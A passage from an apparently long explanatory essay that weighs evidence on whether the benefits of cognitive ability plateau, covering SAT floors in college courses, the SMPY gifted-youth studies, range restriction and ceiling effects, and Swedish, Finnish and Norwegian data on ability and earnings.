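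Tynan, Crede and Harms (2020), in *Are individual characteristics and behaviors necessary-but-not-sufficient conditions for academic success?*, applied the method to college grades. They found patterns consistent with a minimum for admissions test scores, but also for class attendance, perseverance, earlier achievement and a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities. Good grades may require a minimum of each. But all of these commonly correlate with college grades, so the method may instead be finding an empty corner in the scatterplot whenever two measures correlate.

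### A larger test at many colleges

In *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses*, Zhou, Kuncel and Sackett (2024) tried to replicate the Oregon result with data from 31 schools. They included only students who were still majoring in mathematics or physics in their fourth year.

| | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 628 | 526 |
| Average SAT mathematics score | 698 | 698 |
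| Correlation between score and grades | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Students below 600 with grades above 3.5 | 2 | 9 |
| Effect size *d* | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both effect sizes fall just short of Dul's cut-off for necessity. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they replicated the Oregon finding, because the exceptions made up only 0.3% of the mathematics students and 1.7% of the physics students.

Those percentages are misleading because they count the exceptions as a share of all students, most of whom scored far above 600. The relevant figure is the share of low scorers who succeeded. If scores followed a bell curve, about 55 mathematics students and 45 physics students scored below 600, and roughly 4% of those in mathematics and 20% of those in physics got above 3.5. These estimates are rough, partly because scores are capped at 800. Even so, success among low-scoring physics students does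 not look very rare, given that about a third of all the physics students would have got above 3.5.

Defenders of a minimum level can reply that this was an easier test than Oregon's. The grade averages included introductory courses, and grading standards may have differed between colleges. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a second study on one hard course, introductory organic chemistry, using the first-attempt grades of about 47,000 students at 130 colleges.

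| SAT mathematics score | Students | Grade of B or better | Grade of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 400 | 277 | 15% | 3% |
| 400–500 | 2,906 | 27% | 6% |
| 500–600 | 12,843 | 37% | 10% |
| 600–700 | 21,050 | 54% | 17% |
| 700–800 | 11,114 | 67% | 28% |

The effect size was 0.03, and there was no score below which success stopped. The share of A grades grew by a factor of about 1.6 to 2 with every 100 points across the whole scale. This is what a continuous model predicts, and it leaves no obvious place to set a minimum score.

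### Whether a few exceptions refute a floor

Strictly, one genuine exception refutes a claim that a condition is necessary. Dul allows for a weaker version, a "virtually" necessary condition, because an exception may come from a measurement error or from someone who had a substitute for the missing condition. He cites applications to a graduate programme in sociology at Berkeley in 2009. Of the 99 applicants who scored below 620 on the quantitative section of the entrance exam, only one was admitted, after a faculty member vouched for that applicant's quantitative skills. The score was not strictly necessary, but the exception is consistent with the skill being necessary. But an admissions committee can create such a minimum by its own choices, so the case is weak evidence of how much ability the coursework requires.

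Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that some of their exceptions may have been ill on the day of the SAT. This could explain a score just below the line better than one far below it, since the Oregon students who retook the exam typically gained only 20 to 30 points per section. Some students of lower ability will also have had a lucky day and scored above 600, so their successes will not count as exceptions.

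Dul mentions that a condition could still count as necessary if exceptions make up no more than 5% of all observations, a limit he describes as arbitrary. This limit is far too loose when few people have low ability. In the organic chemistry data, under 7% of students scored below 500, so exceptions would have stayed below 5% of the sample even if 70% of these students had earned a grade above B. Only 325 of the 3,183 students, or about 10%, did. Zhou and colleagues think quantitative ability might still be virtually necessary, but because about one in ten low scorers succeeded, it is more accurate to say that low scorers are unlikely to succeed.

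Dul (2026), in a book also titled *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, is stricter. He accepts rare exceptions and recommends studying them as separate cases, but says that many unexplained exceptions are a reason to reject the claim that a condition is necessary. The usual floor model requires only that success below some level be very rare, so a few exceptions do not refute it. But its supporters should say in advance how rare such success must be, and measure its rate among people below that level.

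### Students who leave or never try

Students choose their subjects, and many who struggle switch to something else. Hsu and Schombert note that many Oregon students started the physics sequence and then changed majors, and that only a small fraction of mathematics students attempted the rigorous courses. This selection can make it look as if a subject requires a minimum level of ability when it doesn't. Suppose that low scorers have a 5% chance of succeeding in physics. If 1,000 of them try, about 50 will succeed. If only 20 try, there is a 36% chance that none will, and the upper-left corner of the plot, where low scorers with high grades would appear, will be empty because so few tried.

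For this reason, the lower-left corner of the plot, which shows people with both low ability and low outcomes, also matters. According to *Data analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to the method, having many people there supports a claim of necessity. But these people tend to leave hard majors, so samples of those who stay can miss them. The introductory physics course at Oregon partly avoids this problem because it includes students who later dropped out, though students still had to choose to take it.

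Selection can also hide a minimum ability requirement. The low scorers who remain in a hard major may be unusually diligent or well prepared, and their SAT scores may understate their ability. Their success would then wrongly suggest that an ordinary student with the same score could succeed too. Zhou and colleagues studied only students who had reached the fourth year or completed the course, and they acknowledge that many students of low quantitative ability had probably left by then. Researchers could test for these selection effects by following everyone who starts a subject, or by assigning students to hard courses at random.

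### A floor or a steep curve

A continuous relationship can also leave the upper-left corner nearly empty. *The Bare Necessities of NCA* (Feraco, 2026), a blog post, reports simulations of pairs of variables with an ordinary correlation of about 0.40 and no floor. With 250 people, the average *d* was 0.20, a medium effect on Dul's scale. With 10,000 people it fell to 0.17, because larger samples are more likely to contain the unusual cases that fill the corner.

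Feraco also found that *d* changed with the number of answer options on a questionnaire and with the range of people in the sample, even when the underlying relationship stayed the same. The average *d* rose from 0.08 to 0.17 when he increased the options from four to seven. These results weaken positive findings such as those of Tynan and colleagues, but they mean that a *d* of 0.09 in a selected group of physics students is also poor evidence against a minimum level of ability.

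The number of exceptions is easier to interpret. If scores and grades in the Minnesota researchers' samples followed bell curves and had a straight-line relationship, then given the correlations of 0.38 and 0.30, we would expect about 6 mathematics students and 8 physics students to have scores below 600 and averages above 3.5. Zhou and colleagues found 2 and 9. Their total of 11 is close to the expected 13 or 14, so a floor at 600 isn't needed to explain their data, although the shortfall in mathematics means there could still be one in that subject.

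Dul accepts that the same correlation can reflect either a necessary condition or an ordinary tendency, and that theory has to decide between them. For a floor, the theory must explain why nothing else can compensate for low ability. One way to express this is to multiply the causes:

y = ability × effort

If ability is zero, no amount of effort helps. Hsu and Schombert instead suggest a simple model in which grades depend on the sum of the two:

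y = ability + effort

with both measured in standard deviations. In this model, a student who is one standard deviation lower in ability needs one standard deviation more effort to get the same grade. Few students can make up a large gap, which would make success at the bottom rare, but there is no level below which effort stops working.

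## The case that more ability helps at every level

The psychologist Paul Sackett gives a simple argument for the continuous model in *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?*, from the Association for Psychological Science. If every question on a test targets a useful skill, someone who can answer all of them should do better than someone who can answer 80%. Testing this at the top of the scale requires many high scorers and an outcome on which they can still differ. Supporters of the model have looked for both in large sets of student records and in a study of gifted children that began in 1971.

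### Students and soldiers

In *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011) tested the plateau model, which they call the "good-enough hypothesis", on four American data sets. The data sets covered 170,286 people in total, according to *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011), a NeoAcademic blog post about the paper.

| Data set | Measure of ability | Outcome |
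|---|---|---|
| College Board | SAT scores of students entering 110 colleges in 2006 | First-year grades |
| Project A | Aptitude tests of US soldiers in the 1980s | Ratings of job performance |
| Project TALENT | Tests of high school students in 1960 | College grades |
| National Education Longitudinal Study | Verbal and mathematics tests in eighth grade | College grades |

Arneson and colleagues first checked that the top scores did not bunch at the maximum, which would have hidden differences between the most able people. They then drew a smoothed curve that follows the local average without assuming any shape, and tested whether a curved formula fitted better than a straight line. Finally, they divided the ability scale into four segments, at the mean and at one standard deviation above and below it, and estimated the slope in each.

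In all four data sets, performance kept rising with ability, and the slope was often steeper at the top than at the bottom. The top segments together probably included about 27,000 people, so this pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the slope steepens depends on the units of the test, but the continuous model requires only that the slope be positive. The rise among the best students is more impressive because college grades can't go above an A.

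The evidence is narrower than the total suggests, because more than 150,000 of these people are in the College Board data, where the outcome is first-year college grades, and the evidence on jobs comes from just over 5,000 soldiers. The top segment also starts only one standard deviation above the mean, so a plateau that began much higher would lower that segment's slope, but not to zero. Sackett still thinks it fair to prefer a scholarship candidate at the 99th percentile to one at the 98th. The smoothed curves are more directly relevant to that choice than the segment slopes.

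Straight lines also fit most other data on job performance. Gladstone and Barrett cite a meta-analysis in which only 5–6% of studies showed a nonlinear relationship between ability and performance. If every true relationship were linear, tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce about that share by chance.

### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University, covers much higher levels of ability. Stanley's team gave the SAT to children under 13, about five years before they would normally take it. Gifted children nearly all score close to the maximum on tests for their own age, but their SAT scores spread out like those of ordinary college applicants. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) reports that a mathematics score of 390 was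 enough to put a child in the top 1%.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, stress that the top 1% contains more than a third of the whole range of ability. Few people are in the upper part of that range, though. If IQs follow a bell curve, half of the top 1% score within four points of the cutoff.

Medical Xpress (2007) reports a study that compared children who scored from around 500 to above 700. By age 33, 50% of the top scorers had a doctorate, compared with 30% of those who scored closer to 500 and about 1% of Americans generally. All the children were well above an IQ of 120, so their differences in score would not have mattered if the benefits of ability plateaued at 120.

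The gap between the two gifted groups is 20 percentage points, and the top scorers were 1.7 times as likely to have a doctorate. Researchers often report an odds ratio instead, which here would be

OR = (0.50 / 0.50) / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 2.3

Robertson and colleagues compare the highest and lowest quarters of the top 1% by mathematics score. They conclude that differences in ability within this group lead to different educational, occupational and creative outcomes decades later. Their comparison uses odds ratios, which are close to the ordinary ratio of rates when an outcome is rare but make differences in common outcomes look larger.

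Researchers have also followed children in the top 1 in 10,000. In one group of about 320, 44% had earned a PhD or a degree in medicine or law by age 38, compared with 2% of the general population, and 11.3% had tenure, or a permanent academic post (Vanderbilt University, 2014). A second group of 259 did less well. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 7.5% had tenure and 9% held a patent (Medical Xpress, 2016). The 37% doctorate rate is not far above the 30% among children who scored near 500, so the benefit of very high scores seems to vary between samples. The samples also differed in age and in how children qualified, since a high verbal score alone was enough to enter the most selective groups.

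### Who went on to research and invention

*Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) studied 2,409 SMPY participants who had been in the top 1% before age 13. It used surveys from about age 33, followed by searches of university websites, patents and book listings at least 25 years after the original test. About 7% held a patent, compared with roughly 1% of American adults. Together, the participants had 817 patents and 93 books.

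Park divided achievements into the humanities and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The table shows the average childhood SAT scores of the people who reached each level. A tenure-track post is a university job that can lead to tenure.

| Achievement | STEM: mathematics, verbal | Humanities: mathematics, verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's or master's as highest degree | 575, 450 | 551, 497 |
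| PhD | 642, 499 | 553, 572 |
| Tenure-track post outside the top 50 universities | 659, 478 | 550, 566 |
| Tenure-track post at a top-50 university | 697, 534 | 591, 557 |
| Patent (STEM) or literary publication (humanities) | 626, 471 | 561, 567 |

In STEM, the average combined score rises from 1,025 for people who stopped at a bachelor's or master's degree to 1,231 for those with posts at top-50 universities. People with posts at other universities, however, averaged slightly less than PhD holders as a whole. In the humanities, the average rises by only 100 points between the same two levels.

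Among the 18 people with STEM posts at top-50 universities, the lowest childhood mathematics score was 580, which was higher than the scores of over 60% of all participants. If childhood scores had nothing to do with who got these posts, the chance of all 18 scoring that high would be below 0.4¹⁸, or less than 1 in 14 million. Strong mathematicians' greater tendency to choose science cannot fully explain this result, because participants who chose STEM and stopped at a bachelor's or master's degree averaged 575, below the lowest score in the group of 18.

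Park's figures allow a rough estimate of the chance of success at different levels of ability, which averages among successful people do not give. About 43 participants had STEM tenure-track posts at any university, and their combined scores averaged 1.09 standard deviations above everyone else's. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 66% of these 43 people came from the highest-scoring quarter of the sample and 4% from the lowest. About 4.7% of the top quarter would then have got such a post, compared with 0.3% of the bottom quarter.

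*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 SMPY participants for more than 25 years and compared people whose highest degree was at the same level. At the bachelor's, master's and doctoral levels alike, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the childhood mathematics score. This counts against one way a supporter of the plateau could explain the evidence above, which is that ability only helps people get into good graduate programmes, after which other qualities decide who makes discoveries.

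This is good evidence that ability does more than help people get into degree programmes. But people with the same level of degree can differ in field and university quality, so admission to a good programme could account for part of the rise.

### Special schooling and selected samples

SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists five papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". All five draw on the same study, so a flaw in how it recruited or treated the children could affect them all.

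One possible flaw is that the children received unusual help. A reader commenting on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the participants in one SMPY study of the top 1 in 10,000 had some form of accelerated schooling. This weakens the comparison with the general population, because ordinary children rarely get such opportunities. Acceleration is a less convincing explanation of differences among the gifted, since nearly all of them had some, unless the highest scorers got much more of it.

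Another concern is that talent searches attract ambitious families. Wai (2014) therefore looked for differences within the top 1% in both SMPY and Project TALENT, the survey of high school students that Arneson and colleagues also used. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that the findings within the top 1% hold in both random and nonrandom samples. Recruitment through talent searches is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole pattern.

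### The pattern of abilities and the choice of field

Two people with the same total score can have very different strengths. Park separated total ability from its pattern with two measures:

level = mathematics score + verbal score

tilt = mathematics score − verbal score

Level and tilt were almost uncorrelated in his sample (r = 0.02). People who succeeded in STEM and those who succeeded in the humanities did not differ significantly in level but differed greatly in tilt. Patent holders had averaged 155 points more on mathematics than on verbal reasoning, while published authors had scored slightly higher on the verbal section, a difference in tilt of 1.67 standard deviations. Robertson and colleagues summarize the evidence by saying that the level of ability predicts how much people achieve and its pattern predicts the field.

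Under the continuous model, then, a gain in ability may help with one kind of work much more than another. A researcher who compared only verbal scores with patents could easily conclude, wrongly, that ability had stopped mattering among gifted people, because the relevant ability was mathematical.

Interests and circumstances matter too. In Park's sample, 10.6% of men held a patent compared with 1.3% of women, although the men's average level was only 0.4 standard deviations higher. The men also had a stronger tilt towards mathematics, but a gap this wide must have other causes. Robertson and colleagues found that vocational interests improve predictions of people's careers, and that preferences about work and family often change between ages 25 and 35.

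Recruiting graduate students is a better way to find future inventors than testing children. Vanderbilt University's *SAT accurate predictor of future creativity and success for bright kids* (2006) compares people chosen for their early SAT scores with people recruited as graduate students. In the graduate student group, 32.1% of the men and 20.9% of the women held a patent, compared with 17.8% and 4.3% in the SAT group. Someone who has already entered a research career has shown interest and persistence that a score at age 12 cannot measure.

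### Life outcomes in whole populations

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) compared ability in youth with later occupational, educational, health and social outcomes. It used data on 48,558 people from four representative cohort studies in the United States and the United Kingdom, the earliest dating from 1957.

Brown and colleagues measured the strength of each relationship with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. The average R² for straight-line effects ranged from .002, which is close to zero, to .256, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Allowing the line to bend raised R² by only .001 on average, and most of the larger bends did not recur in other cohorts or survey years. They found no level at which higher scores stopped helping, and no sign that high ability does harm.

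The figure of .001 is weaker evidence against a plateau than it looks, because only about 9% of people have IQs above 120. Suppose an outcome rises in a straight line up to 120 and is then completely flat. Let *z* be ability in standard deviations and *c* = 1.33 the position of the plateau. If ability is normally distributed, a straight line still captures most of the variation that the true curve explains:

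P(z < c)² / Var[min(z, c)] = 0.826 / 0.850 ≈ 97%

If the true curve accounts for 5% of the variation in an outcome, replacing the straight line with that curve would raise R² by only about .0014. For an outcome at the top of the range, where R² is about .256, the gain would be about .007, which is much easier to notice. Outcomes that depend only weakly on ability could therefore have real plateaus even if the average gain is tiny.

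The cohorts are large enough to examine the slope among high scorers directly. A representative sample of 48,558 people should include about 4,400 with IQs above 120, whereas Weiss and colleagues had fewer than 50 in each of their creativity samples.

Debt shows how much a small R² can hide. Gladstone and Barrett, whose inverted U for total debt is described above, found the same shape for debt that people carried on credit or store cards from month to month. By their estimates, the share of people with such debt was:

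| Ability at age ten | Share with card debt at age 46 |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 23.8% |
| Average | 41.1% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 34.2% |

Straight lines fitted separately on either side of the peak confirmed that card debt rose with ability up to that point and fell beyond it. The ordinary correlation between ability and card debt was only 0.05, so a researcher who fitted a single straight line would have seen almost no relationship.

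In the study, card debt rose with ability up to a peak and then fell. This is an exception to the rule that outcomes rise steadily with ability, but it doesn't show that ability stops being useful, because people usually benefit from having less card debt. Most of the other financial outcomes moved in one direction as ability increased.

### Weak correlations and rare achievements

More ability may help at every level but only by a small amount. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* reports a meta-analysis in which intelligence correlated with creative achievement at 0.16, or 0.21 after a correction for unreliable tests. At a correlation of 0.2, intelligence accounts for only 4% of the variation in creative achievement between people. Most of the studies asked people to report their own achievements on a single questionnaire, and the meta-analysis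 left out gifted samples.

A correlation this weak is compatible with large differences in rare achievements. Suppose that ability *x* and achievement *y* are both normally distributed, in standard deviations, with a correlation of *r*. The chance that a person's achievement exceeds some high level *k* is

P(y > k | x) = 1 − Φ((k − r·x) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *r* = 0.2, the chances are:

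| IQ | Among the top 1% of achievers | Among the top 0.1% of achievers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| 115 | 1.5% | 0.16% |
| 130 | 2.5% | 0.30% |
| 145 | 3.9% | 0.55% |

A person with an IQ of 145 is more than four times as likely as an average person to be among the top 1% of achievers, and almost seven times as likely to be among the top 0.1%. In this model more ability always improves the odds, yet over 96% of people at 145 do not reach the top 1%. The small correlations in general samples are therefore compatible with the large ratios in SMPY.

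The calculation assumes that the same straight-line relationship continues into the extremes, where there is little data. Most of the evidence for the continuous model concerns grades, degrees and ordinary careers, and a patent can protect a minor improvement as well as a major invention. One of Park's participants had won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, but one winner is too few to show whether the chance of winning keeps rising within the top 1%. Ability could matter more for work that difficult, or it could matter less if nearly everyone who attempts it is already very able and the outcome depends on luck or resources. Averages over a whole population would not show which is true, and the Swedish finding that ability levels off among the best-paid men is a reason not to assume that the line stays straight.

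## Why the human studies disagree

Studies of very similar people have reached opposite conclusions about whether the benefit of ability plateaus. One reason is that some common features of tests and samples can make the benefit seem to fade when it doesn't. The sharpest disagreement is about earnings. In Swedish data, average ability levels off among the best-paid men, while in Finnish and Norwegian data it rises fastest among the best-paid.

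### How a false plateau can arise

The drop in correlation above an IQ of 120, described earlier for the creativity studies, is an example of range restriction. Its size depends on how narrow the selected group is. Let *r* be the correlation in the whole population and *u* the spread of ability in the selected group as a fraction of the population's spread. The correlation in the group is then

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

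IQs above 130 have a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 15 in the whole population, so *u*, the ratio of the two, is 0.34. A correlation of 0.50 in the population falls to 0.19 in this group, even if each extra IQ point predicts the same gain in both. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing slopes instead of correlations, because selecting people on ability alone doesn't change the slope of a straight line.

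Selecting people on several strengths at once changes the correlation between those strengths. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.41 between Finnish conscripts' cognitive scores and their scores on a test of traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. If job performance is the sum of these two strengths, each measured in standard deviations, and a firm hires the best 10% of applicants, the correlation falls from 0.41 among applicants to about −0.42 among the people hired. This happens because applicants with modest cognitive ability are hired only if they are unusually strong in the other traits.

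| Group | Extra performance that goes with one more unit of ability |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.41 |
| Best 10% | 0.58 |
| Best 1% | 0.38 |

The true effect of ability is 1 in every row. A researcher could recover it by comparing people with equal scores on the other traits, but only after measuring those traits.

A test with too few hard questions creates a different problem. In this invented example, four groups of workers take a test with 40 questions:

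| Average IQ | Average pay | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | €40,000 | 31 |
| 120 | €50,000 | 36 |
| 130 | €60,000 | 39 |
| 140 | €70,000 | 40 |

IQ rises by 10 points with every €10,000 of pay, but the marks rise by 5, then 3, then 1. A graph of marks against pay levels off among the best paid, while a graph of pay against marks gets steeper. This is because an extra mark goes with €2,000 more pay at the bottom and €10,000 more at the top. But if random error decides who gets 39 marks and who gets 40, the two groups will earn about the same.

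The Norwegian armed forces' test of figural matrices, in which people find the missing piece of a pattern, measures above-average ability imprecisely. *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test in the Norwegian Armed Forces* (Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson, 2024) examined the answers of 113,671 adolescents who took the test between 2011 and 2017. Nearly everyone answered the first 10 of the 36 questions correctly. The test was most precise for people far below average. For people half a standard deviation above average, the standard error was already about 10 to 12 IQ points.

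Outcome measures can run out at the top as well. Suppose that students' grades would rise by half a point for every 15 IQ points if there were no maximum, and that students with the same IQ differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. A maximum grade of 4.0 changes the averages as follows:

| IQ | Average with no maximum | Average with a maximum of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 115 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
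| 130 | 3.50 | 3.46 |
| 145 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 160 | 4.50 | 3.96 |

The step from 145 to 160 now appears to add only a third as much as the step from 100 to 115. AI benchmarks have the same problem once the best systems score near the maximum.

Small samples make a correlation between IQ and creativity harder to detect at high IQs. If a correlation of 0.30 in the whole population shrinks to 0.13 above an IQ of 120, a study with 45 people in that range has only about a 13% chance of finding it statistically significant. An 80% chance requires about 490 people above 120, which would take a random sample of about 5,400. Most creativity studies were far smaller, so their failure to find a benefit above 120 is weak evidence of a plateau.

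### The Swedish plateau

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used Swedish government registers to avoid the problem of small samples. The data covered 59,387 men who had taken a compulsory army test of cognitive ability at 18 or 19. The army reported scores on a nine-point scale, with each point worth about half a standard deviation. The researchers averaged each man's wages over 11 years centred on age 40.

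Most studies group people by ability and compare what they earn. Keuschnigg and colleagues instead grouped men by what they earned and compared their average ability. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it stayed flat at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Average ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly.

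The researchers had predicted this pattern from the role of family background and luck. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes the model behind the prediction. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published that model in 2012. In it, people try repeatedly to succeed, and each success makes the next one more likely. The most able people succeed often anyway, so early luck adds little to their record. Moderately able people gain more from early luck, and there are many more of them, so the lucky ones can fill most of the places at the top.

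In this model, more ability still improves everyone's chances of success, even though the average ability of the most successful people can level off or fall.

### Two different questions

"How able are top earners?" and "how much do able people earn?" sound alike but can have very different answers. Suppose that ability and earnings have a straight-line relationship with a correlation of 0.4. Earnings are skewed, so we first rank them and map the ranks onto a bell curve, as test publishers do with IQ scores. The top 1% on a bell curve average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the average ability of the top 1% of earners is

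0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07

standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 116. This is close to the Swedish figure, although the example contains no plateau. The same relationship gives these chances of reaching the top 1% of earners:

| IQ | Chance of being in the top 1% of earners |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 115 | 1.8% |
| 130 | 4.8% |
| 145 | 11% |

A man with an IQ of 145 is about six times as likely to become a top earner as a man with an IQ of 115. Top earners still average only 116, because far more men have IQs near 115 than near 145. That average is therefore no evidence that the chance of becoming a top earner stops rising above a certain IQ.

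The flatness of the Swedish curve is better evidence, because a linear relationship would produce a clear rise. With a correlation of 0.4, men who just reach the top 10% of earners would average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and the top 1% would average 1.07.

But even a flat curve has a narrower meaning than it seems to. Take 10,000 imaginary men, of whom 1,000 are highly able:

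| Annual pay | Chance for a highly able man | Chance for another man | Highly able men | Other men | Share highly able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €60,000–100,000 | 20% | 5% | 200 | 450 | 31% |
| Over €100,000 | 4% | 1% | 40 | 90 | 31% |

The share of highly able men is the same among men who make €60,000 to €100,000 as among men who make more than €100,000, so average ability is the same in both groups. Highly able men are still four times as likely as other men to reach each group, and they earn more on average. But among men who make more than €60,000, one in six makes more than €100,000 whether or not he is highly able, so ability doesn't distinguish high earners from very high earners here.

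Linköping University (2023) also summarizes the Swedish result narrowly, as a finding that wages do not vary with ability among top earners. The conclusion that an IQ above 115 brings no further financial benefit is about a different question, how much able people earn.

### Finland and Norway

Terviö studied the same question as the Swedish researchers, using Finnish registers. His main sample contained about 347,000 men born between 1962 and 1974, and he measured their earnings between ages 35 and 45. Below the top 10% of earners, the Finnish and Swedish graphs looked very similar, with average ability roughly flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and rising after that. Within the top 10%, the Finnish curve kept rising and became steeper.

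Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then extended the comparison to Norway in *Steeper at the Top* (2024), with more than 350,000 men in each country. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher than median earners. The relationship between ability and earnings was steepest at the top, whether the researchers compared ability across earnings ranks or earnings rank across ability levels.

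This does not mean that ability pays off at an increasing rate. Percentiles stretch the scale unevenly, since on a bell curve the gap between the 98th and 99th percentiles is about 11 times as wide as the gap between the 50th and 51st. A straight line therefore looks steeper at the top when researchers plot it against percentiles. If *z* is a man's position in earnings on the bell curve, the average ability percentile of men at that position is

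100 × Φ(r·z / √(2 − r²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this prediction, for a correlation of 0.4, with Terviö's Finnish results.

| Earnings percentile | Average ability percentile, straight line | Average ability percentile, Finland |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | 60 | 60 |
| 90th | 65 | 68 |
| Top | 78 | 80 |

The straight line accounts for almost all of the steepening at the top. The Finnish data are therefore evidence against a plateau, but they are poor evidence that ability matters more among top earners than among other earners.

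The results do depart from the simple model in one way, which is how widely ability varies at different earnings levels. The model predicts that the middle half of men will span about 1.2 standard deviations of ability at every level. They span about 1.5 in the lower half of the earnings distribution but only 0.9 among the top 1% of earners, so men of low ability are rarer at the top than a straight line with even scatter implies. Bratsberg and colleagues also found that the lowest scores were almost absent among top earners, which a supporter of the floor model might cite. But with a correlation of 0.4, only about one in a thousand of the top 1% of earners would score in the bottom 4% on ability, so a floor isn't needed to explain their near absence.

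### What could explain the difference

The Swedish and Finnish studies match in some respects and differ in others:

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 59,387 who joined the labour force in 1991–2003 | About 347,000 born in 1962–74 |
| Age when earning | 11 years around age 40 | 35–45 |
| Income | Wages | Wages and business income |
| Ability test | Four parts, before military service | Three parts, in the first weeks of service |
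| Share of men tested | 94% | 80% |

Age probably does not explain the disagreement. Persistent Ruminator's blog post *IQ & Income* notes that the Swedish curve is nearly flat at the top 10 years into men's careers but still rises after 20, and suggests that the Swedish study measured men too early in their careers. But the Swedish study's main result covers the same ages as the Finnish study's. When Terviö narrowed the range to ages 35 to 40, the Finnish curve hardly changed.

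The choice between euros and ranks doesn't explain the difference either. A change of scale can make a slope shallow but not flat, and Keuschnigg and colleagues also found a flat slope across the top 10 percentiles of earners.

The type of income might matter more. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) studied Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975. One standard deviation more ability was associated with about 22% higher labour earnings and, among men who had any capital income, such as dividends and interest, about 80% more of it. If able business owners take their profits as dividends, they will drop out of the top wage groups, and their absence will lower the average ability there. But Finnish owners have tax reasons to do the same, and leaving out business income made little difference to Terviö's results.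 This explanation works only if the practice was much more common in Sweden.

The Finnish records also have a ceiling, because each year every wage in the top 1% is replaced with that group's median. This blurs the differences among the highest paid. Terviö expects this to flatten the Finnish curve, if it has any effect, so it can't explain why that curve is steeper.

A ceiling on the Swedish ability test is also an unlikely cause. The top band of a nine-point scale normally contains 4% of people and starts at an IQ of about 126, so it hides all differences above that level. About 15% of the Swedish men scored 8 or 9, compared with the intended 11%, so the scores were somewhat bunched at the top. But the average in every top pay group was below 7, which left plenty of room for higher scores. If the relationship were a straight line, the ceiling on such a scale would shrink the rise within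 the top 10% of earners by only about 15%. Terviö also compared the Finnish nine-point scores with much finer ones and found almost the same curve.

Norway gives another reason to doubt this explanation. It used the matrices test that Helland-Riise and colleagues found so imprecise for able people, but Norwegian ability scores kept rising among top earners. Helland-Riise and colleagues' data come from later cohorts than the earnings study, so the ceiling may have been less severe for the older men in that study. The three countries' tests also appear to be about equally reliable. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026) reports correlations between first and second attempts of 0.76 to 0.88 for the parts of the Finnish test and 0.72 to 0.90 for the parts of the Norwegian one. *How intelligence and emotional control are related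 to suicidal behavior* reports a correlation of 0.81 for the whole Swedish test, though only 107 men took it twice.

Terviö considers whether some future top earners in Sweden made little effort on the test, perhaps because they took it before the army had decided who would serve. The Finnish data leave out men who never served, including about 15% of the best paid. To flatten the Finnish curve, however, these missing men would have to be very unusual. The top 1% score about 0.37 standard deviations higher than men at the 90th percentile, so the missing 15% would have to score

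0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5

standard deviations below the other top earners, which means an average IQ below 80. Missing men cannot plausibly account for the Finnish rise, though careless answers could still have lowered the scores of some top earners in Sweden.

Chance is not a good explanation either. The Swedish top 1% contains about 590 men, and the standard error of their average score is about 0.08 points on the nine-point scale. A linear relationship with a correlation of 0.4 predicts a rise of about one point within the top 10%, which would almost certainly have shown up in the data.

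The Swedish study's rule for including men may also help explain the disagreement. According to the researchers, quoted in Wash Park Prophet (2023), they started with 670,203 men who began full-year work between 1991 and 2003. They kept fewer than a tenth of them, mainly because they needed a test score and 11 years of earnings for each man. Terviö's Finnish curve kept its shape when he required all 11 years of earnings, but he included men regardless of when they had started work. A rule based on starting dates could leave out some kinds of high earner.

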